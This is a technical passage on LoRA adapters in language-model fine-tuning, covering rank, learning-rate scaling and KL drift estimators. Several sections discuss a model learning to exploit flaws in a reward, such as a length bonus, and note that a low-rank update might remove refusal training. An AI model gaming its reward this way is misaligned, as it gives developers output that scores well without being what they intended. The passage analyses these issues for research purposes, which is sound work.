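The guarantee holds whatever the reward measures. If a very small adapter scores well on the training prompts by exploiting a flaw in the reward, the theorem implies that it will score well on new prompts too. The reward in the theorem need not be the one used in training, so a developer who has a more trustworthy measure can bound that instead. But compactness by itself protects only against overfitting to the training prompts, not against over-optimization.

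### Random and learned directions

Intrinsic dimension is the total number of trainable numbers, while rank is the number of directions within each matrix. A random subspace with $d = 1$ has one trainable number, but that number multiplies a random matrix that will normally have full rank. A rank-1 adapter on a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, and training uses them to choose the directions. A low intrinsic dimension therefore makes it plausible that a low rank is enough, but doesn't prove it.

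*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu et al., 2025) compared learned directions with random ones in reinforcement learning on mathematics, without a KL penalty. Standard LoRA averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, between the untrained model's 40.5% and full fine-tuning's 44.9%. Freezing $A$ at its random starting values gave 43.0%. VeRA, which freezes both matrices and trains only scaling vectors, gave 40.7%.

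Random input directions were therefore good enough in this test, as long as training could choose the output directions. The VeRA result is harder to interpret because VeRA also trains far fewer parameters, and Yin and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method.

### Rank 1 and below in reinforcement learning

Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on two sets of mathematics problems and found that rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning within the noise of the runs. The company chose Llama because Qwen models had been pretrained on data that improves mathematics, which makes it harder to isolate what reinforcement learning adds. When it trained Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set, the learning curves for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks were almost identical, each at its best learning rate.

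Thinking Machines had expected this from a count of the information in the reward. In a basic policy-gradient method, the update for each response is

$$G = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \times \text{advantage},$$

where the advantage is the reward minus the average for the group. The policy produced the response itself, so the gradient on the left contains no new information about the reward function. Only the advantage does, and a pass/fail result carries at most one bit. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each, which makes at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for this model has three million parameters.

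Comparing parameters with bits requires knowing how many bits each parameter can store. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters to memorize random tokens, which have no pattern the adapters could learn to compress them. Rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. At two bits each, three million parameters hold six million bits, about 19 times what the reward could supply.

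The actual amount of information is lower still. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, a pass/fail check yields 0.47 bits per response on average, and a problem that the policy never solves yields nothing. A reward model's graded scores can carry more, but with 16 distinguishable levels the total is still only 1.28 million bits. The count changes if the training signal grades every token. *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses such a signal and notes that its information grows with the length of the response.

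In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter has. Their method, TinyLoRA, trains only a few numbers that control how to mix the leading singular directions of each weight matrix. Layers can share these numbers, so the total can fall to one. With 13 parameters and no KL penalty, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%.

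The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. The run drew four responses to each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the reward could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. Most of the improvement required only a tiny part of that.

In a second experiment, with harder problems and a small KL penalty, training 196 parameters gave 87% of full fine-tuning's average improvement across six benchmarks. In the same experiment, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.7% after full fine-tuning, so it met the 90% threshold without any training and the intrinsic dimension is zero. For models that are already competent, the share of the improvement is a better measure than the share of the fully fine-tuned score.

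These figures describe how little reinforcement learning had to add to particular models. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models, smaller models needed more than larger ones, and all the tasks were mathematical. Morris and colleagues suggest that the models already had the necessary knowledge and mainly had to change their style, for example by writing longer answers. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) supports the broader pattern, finding that after ordinary reinforcement learning, keeping only the rank-1 part of each matrix's change preserved most of the mathematics performance.

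Yin and colleagues conclude instead that rank-1 adapters are too small for learning to reason. Their main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, so the trend with model size may explain part of the disagreement, and the shared learning rate may explain more. Rank-1 parity is well supported on mathematics for models of about eight billion parameters with tuned learning rates, but it is less certain for small models.

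### Why a low rank does not filter out a flawed reward

A constraint *binds* if loosening it would change the result. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, raising the rank above 1 usually does not increase the reward, so the rank limit does not bind and cannot stop the model from learning to exploit a flaw in the reward.

Lowering the adapter's capacity until it restricts learning could make matters worse. Suppose a reward model favours accurate replies but also rewards length. Accuracy may depend on many unrelated facts, while "write more" is a single tendency across all prompts. If Morris and colleagues are right about style, 13 parameters are enough to teach a model to write more. A tight limit could then prevent the model from learning much of the intended behaviour while still letting it exploit the length bonus. This is an argument, not an experimental result, because the rank-1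 comparisons scored answers with automatic checks rather than flawed reward models.

The answers a policy samples matter more than the adapter's capacity, as Tan and colleagues showed by training the same rank-4 adapter in two ways. They planted secret codes in the training data, each appearing only as the answer to a question. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes. GRPO stored none of it, although the adapter had enough capacity. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the data, at most ten of the policy's 1,536 sampled answers matched it, so the policy received almost no reward.

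On three-digit addition, where the policy often sampled the correct answer, GRPO did store some information about individual training examples. The one-bit limit applies only to the reward, and reinforcing a response makes its whole text more likely. A rank-1 adapter can therefore learn an exploit that the policy produces often, but no rank lets GRPO reinforce an exploit that the policy never produces.

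A low rank can still help to keep training stable. Kazakov and Javat trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and no KL penalty on difficult mathematics problems, using the same training recipe at each rank:

| Rank | 1 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so the collapse was a failure of optimization, not capacity. High rank alone was not enough to cause it. QuanTA, an adapter whose update can approach full rank, reached 84.0%, and Thinking Machines saw no collapse at high ranks in its own set-up. Lowering the rank to 16 may well fix a run that collapses at rank 128, but that would not be evidence that rank 16 prevents over-optimization. Over-optimization is a different problem, because it raises the reward, whereas a collapse destroys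 it.

### Where capacity runs out

Supervised fine-tuning supplies information with every token, and on large datasets a low rank limits learning. In Thinking Machines' supervised runs, low-rank adapters at first learned as fast as full fine-tuning, then fell behind. Higher-rank adapters kept up for more steps. After an adapter fell behind, its loss kept falling, but each further step reduced it by less.

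Tan and colleagues showed the limit more directly with random sequences. Each sequence holds 704 bits, and a rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B has 550,000 parameters. Within 16,000 training steps, the adapter stored 98% of the information in 800 sequences, 93% in 1,600 and 54% in 3,200. Longer training raised the 54% figure somewhat.

A developer can roughly estimate the rank needed to memorize a real text dataset. According to Thinking Machines, the loss on typical datasets is around one bit per token, so memorizing 100 million tokens takes at most about 100 million bits. If an adapter stores two bits per parameter, holding that much would take a rank of about 17 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Useful learning needs a lower rank than this, because a model can learn general patterns without memorizing the text.

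Many alignment datasets are much smaller. The responses to InstructGPT's 13,000 supervised prompts would total 2.6 million tokens if they averaged 200 tokens each, and a rank-1 adapter on the same Llama model could hold all of them. A low rank therefore doesn't establish that the adapter limited what the policy learned.

An adapter's capacity also depends on which matrices it modifies. In a small test model, adapters on the MLP layers (which process each token separately) stored 1.5 times as much information as adapters of the same size on the attention layers (which combine information across tokens). Capacity per parameter also rose with rank, from 2.4 bits at rank 1 to 3.4 bits at rank 16.

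Even where limited capacity constrains training, it restricts how much the policy memorizes, not how far its outputs move. It probably excludes rare details before common patterns, because repetition makes information easier to store. In the planted-secret experiment, supervised training stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit code that appeared once, and 23.8 bits when the code appeared 16 times. A tight limit might therefore keep out a few mislabelled examples, but probably not a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

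### Preference and safety data

The few tests on alignment data also favour very low ranks. *LoRTA* (2024) trained Llama2-7B with DPO on preference pairs. An adapter with about 4,000 parameters and a rank-1 LoRA adapter with 524,000 had comparable validation losses, and higher ranks did not improve the results. Because DPO has its own constraint (here with $\beta = 0.1$), this shows only that preference learning needs few parameters.

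*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) used rank 1 with DPO to prevent overfitting to the training environments, on the grounds that the adapter's parameter count was far smaller than the dataset. The adapter had 0.02% as many parameters as the model. For an 8-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.6 million parameters, which could store about three million bits, so a small percentage does not by itself rule out memorization.

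In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on harmful requests paired with refusals. Of the ranks they tested on a 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and performance on mathematics, and nearly the best between safety and performance on science questions. Full fine-tuning changed most layers along many more directions. Refusal seems to need very few directions, so a rank-1 update might also be able to remove it.

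Xue and Mirzasoleiman theorize, using a simplified linear model, that a rank higher than the task needs damages an existing ability roughly in proportion to the surplus rank divided by that ability's intrinsic dimension. Surplus rank should therefore harm complex abilities, such as reasoning, less than simple ones. Consistent with this, LoRA lost its advantage when they gave the same safety training to an instruction-tuned model, where the ability to be preserved was instruction following. A low rank may thus protect some abilities and not others, even when the adapter learns its new task equally well.

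## Setting the learning rate and scale

How far an adapter moves a weight matrix depends mainly on the step size, which comes from the learning rate, the scaling factor $\alpha$ and the starting values of $A$. KL is locally quadratic, so doubling a small step in a fixed direction roughly quadruples the drift. Forgetting also tends to increase with step size. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that higher learning rates in vision models generally brought larger internal changes and more forgetting, with or without adapters.

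A shared learning rate makes for an unfair comparison because it gives an adapter and full fine-tuning steps of very different sizes.

### The first Adam step

For example, an adapter with $\alpha = 32$ and $r = 16$ might be trained on a 4096 by 4096 matrix with a learning rate $\eta$. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. On the first step the estimate equals the gradient's own size, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by $\eta$, up or down.

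1. In full fine-tuning, all 16.8 million entries move by $\eta$. The Frobenius norm of the update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $4096\,\eta$.
2. In LoRA, $B$ starts at zero, so $A$ has no gradient and stays where it is. Each entry of $B$ moves by $\eta$.
3. The entries of $A$ start uniform within $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$. Their mean square is $1/(3 \times 4096)$, so each row of $A$ has a squared length of about $1/3$.
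4. Each row of $\Delta B\,A$ adds or subtracts the 16 rows of $A$, scaled by $\eta$. Random rows in 4,096 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to $16\eta^2/3$.
5. With 4,096 such rows, the norm of $\Delta B\,A$ is $\eta\sqrt{4096 \times 16/3} \approx 148\,\eta$. Multiplying by $\alpha/r = 2$ gives about $296\,\eta$.

The adapter's step is thus about 14 times smaller. If both steps pointed in equally sensitive directions, the adapter's would produce about 190 times less KL. An experimenter might then attribute the smaller KL to low rank, even though full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate could also have achieved it.

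The calculation assumes no weight decay, the same learning rate for $A$ and $B$, and a negligible $\varepsilon$ (the small constant that keeps Adam from dividing by zero). It also assumes the default initialization in Hugging Face's PEFT library, which matches the reference implementation by Hu and colleagues.

The factor of 14 applies to weights, and the gap in outputs can be wider. Suppose the batch is a single example whose 4,096 inputs to the layer are all +1 or −1. Full fine-tuning then changes each output of the layer by $4096\,\eta$, because all the weight changes push that output in the same direction. The adapter changes each output by only about $15\,\eta$, because the fixed random rows of $A$ are nearly orthogonal to the input. This gap narrows once $B$ is no longer zero and $A$ can also change.

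### Why rank hardly matters at first

The factor $1/r$ turns the sum of $r$ rank-one pieces in $BA$ into an average. Thinking Machines point out that every piece has the same expected first update, since the rows of $A$ all come from the same distribution. The expected first update of the average therefore doesn't depend on $r$.

The same reasoning applies to the loss. If $G$ is the gradient for the full matrix and $a_i$ is the $i$-th row of $A$, the first step lowers the loss by approximately

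$$\eta\,\alpha \cdot \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \lVert G a_i \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A higher rank makes this average less noisy but doesn't change its expected value. In practice the early learning curves at different ranks were so close that Thinking Machines worried a bug was causing the code to ignore the rank. Rank made some difference in longer runs, where the best learning rate was lower at rank 1 than at higher ranks, but it changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

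This result depends on Adam. Under plain gradient descent, the first update contains two factors of $\alpha/r$. Adam removes one of them because it discards the scale of the gradient.

The norm of the first step is $\alpha\sqrt{d/(3r)}\,\eta$, where $d$ is the number of rows in the matrix, so a rank-1 adapter moves the weights four times as far as a rank-16 adapter for the same expected reduction in loss. Most of the extra movement is along random directions that don't help with the task but may still change the outputs. Early in training, there is therefore no reason to expect a low rank to cause less drift at equal reward, and it may well cause more.

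### The α/√r alternative and other conventions

PEFT scales the update by $\alpha/r$ by default, but Hugging Face also provides a setting, `use_rslora`, that changes the factor to $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, used this version to keep the adapter's gradients from shrinking as rank grows. The two conventions hold different things constant, as the first-step calculation shows for $\alpha = 32$:

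| Rank | Step norm with α/r (multiples of η) | Full fine-tuning's step relative to it | Step norm with α/√r (multiples of η) | First-step loss reduction with α/√r (rank 1 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,182 | 3.5 times | 1,182 | 1 |
| 16 | 296 | 14 times | 1,182 | 4 |
| 64 | 148 | 28 times | 1,182 | 8 |
| 256 | 74 | 55 times | 1,182 | 16 |

Scaling by $\alpha/r$ keeps the early loss reduction the same across ranks, but the weight change shrinks as rank increases. With $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, the weight change stays the same and the loss falls faster at higher ranks. "Rank 64, $\alpha = 32$" alone doesn't specify which scaling applies, and at that rank the two updates differ by a factor of eight.

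Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, extended the analysis beyond the first step. They replaced Adam with an optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient, and asked which learning rate keeps the change in a layer's output from vanishing or exploding as width and rank grow. With a multiplier of $1/r$, this rate does not depend on rank. It should fall as $r^{-1/4}$ with a multiplier of $1/\sqrt{r}$, and as $r^{-1/2}$ with a constant multiplier. Their sweeps agreed with the predictions for the $1/r$ and constant multipliers, apart from small deviations that they attribute to finite ranks and grid spacing. *Function-Space Learning Rates* (2025) approaches the same problem by measuring step size as the change in a network's outputs.

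The common rule $\alpha = 2r$ cancels the $1/r$, so it is easy to adopt a constant multiplier unintentionally. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) used this rule and found that Adam's best learning rate on a mathematics dataset fell from $10^{-3}$ at rank 2 to $7 \times 10^{-5}$ at rank 512. This 14-fold drop is close to the 16-fold drop that Chen and colleagues' theory predicts. The best rate at rank 2 was the highest one tested, so the true drop may be larger.

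Using the same learning rate for every rank can reverse a conclusion about safety. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies student models that pick up a trait, such as a fondness for cats, from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks. At one shared rate, transfer was weak at the lowest ranks, peaked in the middle and fell again at high ranks, which could suggest that a very low rank protects the student. The lowest-rank adapters had trained very little in that comparison because their best rate was much higher than the shared one.

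### Two quantities that govern an adapter

At a given rank, four settings appear to control an adapter: $\alpha$, the learning rates of the two matrices ($LR_A$ and $LR_B$), and the standard deviation of the starting entries of $A$ ($\mathrm{init}_A$). Thinking Machines show that, under Adam with $\varepsilon = 0$, two of them are redundant. For any positive $p$ and $q$, training is unchanged if one makes all of these replacements together:

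$$\alpha \to \frac{\alpha}{pq}, \quad \mathrm{init}_A \to p\,\mathrm{init}_A, \quad LR_A \to p\,LR_A, \quad LR_B \to q\,LR_B.$$

The replacements make $A$ larger by a factor of $p$ and $B$ larger by a factor of $q$ throughout training, and the smaller $\alpha$ cancels both. Two combinations of settings survive:

- $\alpha \cdot \mathrm{init}_A \cdot LR_B$ sets the size of the first updates, and so the initial slope of the learning curve.
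- $\mathrm{init}_A / LR_A$ sets roughly how many steps $A$ needs to move well away from its random start.

For the 4096-wide matrix, $\mathrm{init}_A$ is about 0.009, so $A$ needs at least 90 or so steps to change substantially at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, and only about nine at $10^{-3}$. Until then, the adapter mostly learns which outputs to attach to a fixed set of random input directions.

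Hu and colleagues observed that tuning $\alpha$ is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate. The match is only approximate because doubling $\alpha$ doubles the first updates without changing the timescale for $A$, while doubling the learning rate doubles the first updates and halves that timescale. The size of the first updates matters more for judging drift. If two teams both report a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ at rank 16, but one uses $\alpha = 16$ and the other $\alpha = 64$, their first updates differ by a factor of four.

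The effective step size also changes during a run. Updates to $A$ have little effect while $B$ is small and a larger effect as $B$ grows, so a constant learning rate behaves like a rising one. Thinking Machines found that by the end of its full supervised runs, $B$ had a larger spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input) than $A$.

### The ratio of best learning rates

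Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A fit to sweeps over 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8, and preliminary evidence suggested about 15 for runs under roughly 100 steps. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* still recommends ten, and warns that people who keep their full fine-tuning rate often conclude that LoRA works poorly. In a guide to reproducing the Thinking Machines results, Hugging Face trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for a rank-1 adapter and $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning, and the reward curves matched.

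The first-step ratio of 14 is close to the measured ratio of ten partly by coincidence. At rank 256 the same calculation gives 55, but the best learning rate hardly changes with rank. A different derivation by Thinking Machines, based on a full-rank adapter, predicts a ratio equal to the model's hidden size divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a hidden size of 4,096 and $\alpha = 32$. They say they have no adequate theory for the measured ratio.

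The ratio also depends on how the adapters are initialized. Chen and colleagues reversed the usual scheme, using random values in $B$ and zeros in $A$, with a multiplier of 1. The best learning rate was then nearly the same at every rank and, in most models, close to the best rate for full fine-tuning. This also held for GRPO on grade-school mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Since changing the initialization removes most of the difference, LoRA's higher rate is not evidence that low-rank updates are inherently gentler.

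O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a much larger ratio in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models on four customer datasets, using one pass over 5,000 examples and adapters of rank 64 with $\alpha = 32$. The best learning rate for LoRA was about $10^{-3}$ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, while full fine-tuning did best near $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The median ratio of the LoRA rate to the full fine-tuning rate was about 33.

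The multipliers of 33 and 10 disagree less than they seem to. Neighbouring rates on O'Neill and colleagues' grids differ by about a factor of three, so moving either optimum by one grid point can turn 33 into 10. The loss is also nearly flat around the optimum, and O'Neill and colleagues describe the fitted multiplier as loosely identified. The schedule may explain part of the remaining difference. Thinking Machines held the learning rate constant, whereas O'Neill and colleagues lowered it along a cosine curve. When O'Neill and colleagues tried a constant rate for LoRA on Qwen3-8B, it did better than the cosine schedule at $10^{-4}$, about the same at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and worse at $10^{-3}$. A constant schedule would thus favour a lower LoRA rate, although they did not run the same test for full fine-tuning.

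O'Neill and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in 72 comparisons matched on model, dataset and batch size, using the best learning rate from each method's own grid. Full fine-tuning never had the higher validation loss. LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement over the model before fine-tuning, and at the study's default settings the average loss gap shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.003 at 32 billion. Performance this close makes it possible to compare drift at matched performance. However, O'Neill and colleagues used supervised data and measured loss, so their results don't show which method moved the model further.

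They also varied the adapter's rank and $\alpha$ at a fixed learning rate of $10^{-3}$. Loss improved up to about rank 64, and at that rank $\alpha = 32$ was better than 16 or 64. Since they did not retune the learning rate for each setting, $\alpha = 32$ may have done best only because it gave the best step size at that rate. There was little room to raise the rate, since at $3 \times 10^{-3}$ some runs became unstable, especially in larger models, and 38 failed to improve on the untrained model.

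### The same behaviour at a shifted rate

*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) compared the two methods by how a learned behaviour works inside the model, a check that doesn't depend on the loss. A language model stores vectors for the tokens it has processed (the KV cache) and uses them as it generates text. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer English prompts in German, then replaced the trained model's stored vectors for almost the whole prompt with those of the original model. If German persisted, the trained weights could produce it without the vectors they had computed for that part of the prompt.

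Measured by the share of answers in German, full fine-tuning behaved like LoRA at about eight times the learning rate. At a shared rate of $10^{-5}$, the fully fine-tuned model gave about 60% of its answers in German and the LoRA model gave none, but LoRA reached 64% at $10^{-4}$. Multiplying full fine-tuning's rates by 7.7 made the two methods' curves of German share against learning rate nearly coincide. Training the adapter's target matrices at full rank gave the same curve as training every weight, so the shift came from the form of the update, not the choice of matrices.

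The factor of eight comes from one behaviour in one model, with adapters scaled by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, so it does not exactly replicate the tenfold ratio. This scaling may also explain why persistence varied with rank at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, where German persisted in 10–17% of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65% at rank 512. With $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, a higher-rank adapter learns faster at the same learning rate. At $10^{-5}$, where steps were small, rank made no difference to whether German persisted.

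### Which layers to adapt

Hu and colleagues put adapters only on the attention matrices, and many later teams did the same. Thinking Machines found this clearly worse than adapting only the MLP layers, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Adapting both was no better than adapting the MLP layers alone. Parameter count does not explain the difference, because attention adapters at rank 256 did worse than MLP adapters at rank 128, although both had about 0.25 billion parameters. One explanation they offer is that early training follows the combined gradient of all the weights, and most of the weights are in the MLP layers.

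Other tasks show a similar pattern. *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026) tested adapters that stored the contents of documents. Attention-only adapters were consistently the weakest, and adapting all linear layers gave no consistent gain over adapting only the MLP layers. For safety training with rank-1 adapters, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that MLP-only adapters gave about the same trade-off between safety and reasoning as adapters on both attention and MLP layers. They got the best results by adapting only the up projection, the MLP matrix that expands each token's vector, and found that the middle layers mattered more than the early or late ones.

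The choice of layers also changes the step size. By the first-step formula, an adapter on all linear layers of Llama-3.1-8B has about twice the total norm of an attention-only adapter at the same rank, $\alpha$ and learning rate. An attention-only adapter may therefore drift less because it takes a smaller step and learns more slowly. To show that the restriction itself helps, an experimenter would have to raise the attention-only adapter's learning rate until both adapters reached the same reward.

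### Judging a comparison

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 studies of LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at one fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate separately for ten methods, including standard LoRA, the methods' best results were within 1–2% of one another. In one set of runs, PiSSA's best rate was about a tenth of standard LoRA's, which they link to a more sharply curved loss at PiSSA's starting point. The PiSSA collapses that Zhang and colleagues saw in reinforcement learning may therefore be partly due to too high a learning rate.

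Comparisons of forgetting are just as sensitive, and in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) the ranking of LoRA and full fine-tuning changed with the rate chosen.

A sweep is still needed when using the tenfold ratio. Alderete and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, at the conventional rates of $2 \times 10^{-4}$ for LoRA and $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning led by 2.1 percentage points. They then tried six rates for each method on separate validation data, and both did best at a quarter of the conventional rate. The tenfold ratio was right, but both conventional rates were too high, which hurt LoRA more. In new runs at the selected rates, with 15 random seeds per method, LoRA led by 0.4 points and the two methods were statistically equivalent within a preset margin.

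Any claim that adapters drift, forget or learn less than full fine-tuning needs a separate learning-rate sweep for each method, rank and choice of layers compared. Each sweep should include rates above and below the best one, because a best rate at the edge of the grid may not be the true optimum.

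## Measuring how far the model has moved

To compare an adapter with a KL penalty, a developer needs to measure drift the same way in both runs. The phrase "KL from the reference model" leaves open the order of the two distributions, whether KL is measured per token or per response, the prompts, and the estimator. Changing any of these can change which run appears to have drifted more.

### Order, unit and prompts

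Reverse KL needs responses from the policy. Reinforcement learning generates those anyway, so the only extra computation is scoring them with the reference model. Forward KL needs responses from the reference model. Since that model never changes, a developer can generate one set before training and score it with every checkpoint of every run, which compares all the policies on the same text. The names are not standard, so it is safer to write out the order of the arguments. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025), for example, calls KL(reference, policy) the reverse KL.

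Drift also adds up over a response. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, for responses of a fixed length, the KL of the whole response equals its length times the mean KL per token. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response has a KL of 2 nats and a 1,000-token response has a KL of 10 nats. A run that teaches the policy to write longer answers can therefore have a higher KL per response than another run but a lower KL per token. The per-token figure also depends on how it is averaged. If one response has 10 nats over 100 tokens and another has 9 nats over 900 tokens, pooling all the tokens gives 0.019 nats per token, while averaging the two per-response means gives 0.055.

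The penalty acts on the training prompts, but forgetting happens on other prompts. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that once a model's predictions on a task have fully converged, any later rise in its cross-entropy loss on that task equals the forward KL between its old and new predictions on the task's own inputs.

Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, define drift as forward KL on a chosen set of reference prompts. They show that if this KL is $D$ per response, training can raise the average probability of any set of undesirable responses by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. This limit is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats, but at 2 nats it reaches 100 points and no longer restricts anything. For a 500-token response, 0.02 nats is only 0.00004 per token, so the guarantee will rarely help with long answers.

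Two forward KL values may also come from different prompts. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports forward KL on tasks the model should retain, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues report it on the new task.

### Three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to estimate KL from samples. For reverse KL, let $y$ be a response drawn from the policy and let $r = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. The estimators are

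$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r.$$

The log-ratio $k_1$ averages to the KL by definition, but it is negative for many individual samples, so positive and negative values have to cancel. The half squared log-ratio $k_2$ is never negative, but its average is not exactly the KL. Schulman gets $k_3$ by adding $r - 1$ to $k_1$. This doesn't change the average, because $r$ averages to 1 under the policy, and $k_3$ is never negative because $\log r$ is never larger than $r - 1$.

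Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 50%. One policy has moved slightly, to 55% and 45%, and another has moved a long way, to 90% and 10%.

| Policy (true reverse KL) | Estimator | Value on response 1 | Value on response 2 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 (0.0050) | $k_1$ | 0.0953 | −0.1054 | 0.0050 | 0.0998 |
| | $k_2$ | 0.0045 | 0.0056 | 0.0050 | 0.0005 |
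| | $k_3$ | 0.0044 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 | 0.0007 |
| 90/10 (0.368) | $k_1$ | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| | $k_2$ | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| | $k_3$ | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

Near the reference model, the standard deviation of $k_1$ is 20 times the quantity it estimates, while $k_2$ and $k_3$ are almost exact. Further away, $k_2$ is 23% too low and $k_3$ is slightly noisier than $k_1$.

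Schulman found a similar pattern with normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_3$. Estimating the KL with a standard error of 10% would thus take about 40,000 samples with $k_1$ and 200 with $k_3$. At a true KL of 0.5, it would take about 400 and 290. This time $k_2$ overestimated the KL, by 0.2% at the smaller value and 25% at the larger, so its bias can go in either direction.

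Schulman writes that $k_3$ appears to be a strictly better estimator than $k_2$, and it is a good default for small drift. It can fail badly when the policy has almost stopped giving a response that the reference model gives often. If the policy in the example moves to 99.9% and 0.1%, the true KL is 0.69 nats, but most of the average of $k_3$ comes from the rare response, where its value is 493. A batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of missing that response, and $k_3$ then gives 0.19, while $k_1$ gives 0.69. Logging both takes almost no extra computation, and a persistent gap between them suggests that the samples are missing such responses.

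*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise in sampled KL estimates without adding bias, by averaging over the whole next-token distribution at each position instead of scoring only the sampled token. For a one-token response, this gives the exact KL.

All of these estimates need samples from the right distribution. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but estimates neither forward nor reverse KL. Scoring a supervised dataset's target answers therefore does not measure reverse KL, and sampling at a temperature of 0.7 but scoring at 1 has the same problem.

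### Why a good estimate can make a bad penalty

An estimator that is right on average can still push the policy in the wrong direction when it serves as a penalty. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, explain this by splitting the gradient of an estimate $k$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta k] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta].$$

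The correct gradient is the sum of two terms. The first, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta k]$, covers how the estimate $k$ changes on responses that the policy has already sampled. The second, $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, covers how the policy changes which responses it samples. If the estimate goes into the loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first term because it holds the samples fixed. If the estimate goes into the reward, training uses only the second.

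For $k_1$, the loss term is $\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. Using $k_1$ in the loss therefore adds noise but no penalty on average, whatever the coefficient. It gives the correct gradient when used in the reward, because the loss term missing there is zero.

Using $k_3$ as a loss term gives the gradient of *forward* KL at each token, given the text the policy has written so far. GRPO normally uses this form. Tang and Munos call its restraining effect incidental, because it comes entirely from the $r - 1$ that Schulman added to reduce noise. They also show that $k_2$, the only biased estimator of the three, gives the correct gradient when used as a loss, at least for a single choice. Over a sequence, a loss computed token by token still leaves out each token's influence on later ones.

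These are the gradients for the 90/10 policy above, with respect to the gap between its two logits. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient |
|---|---|
| True reverse KL | 0.198 |
| $k_1$ in the reward | 0.198 |
| $k_1$ in the loss | 0 |
| $k_2$ in the loss | 0.198 |
| $k_3$ in the loss | 0.400 |
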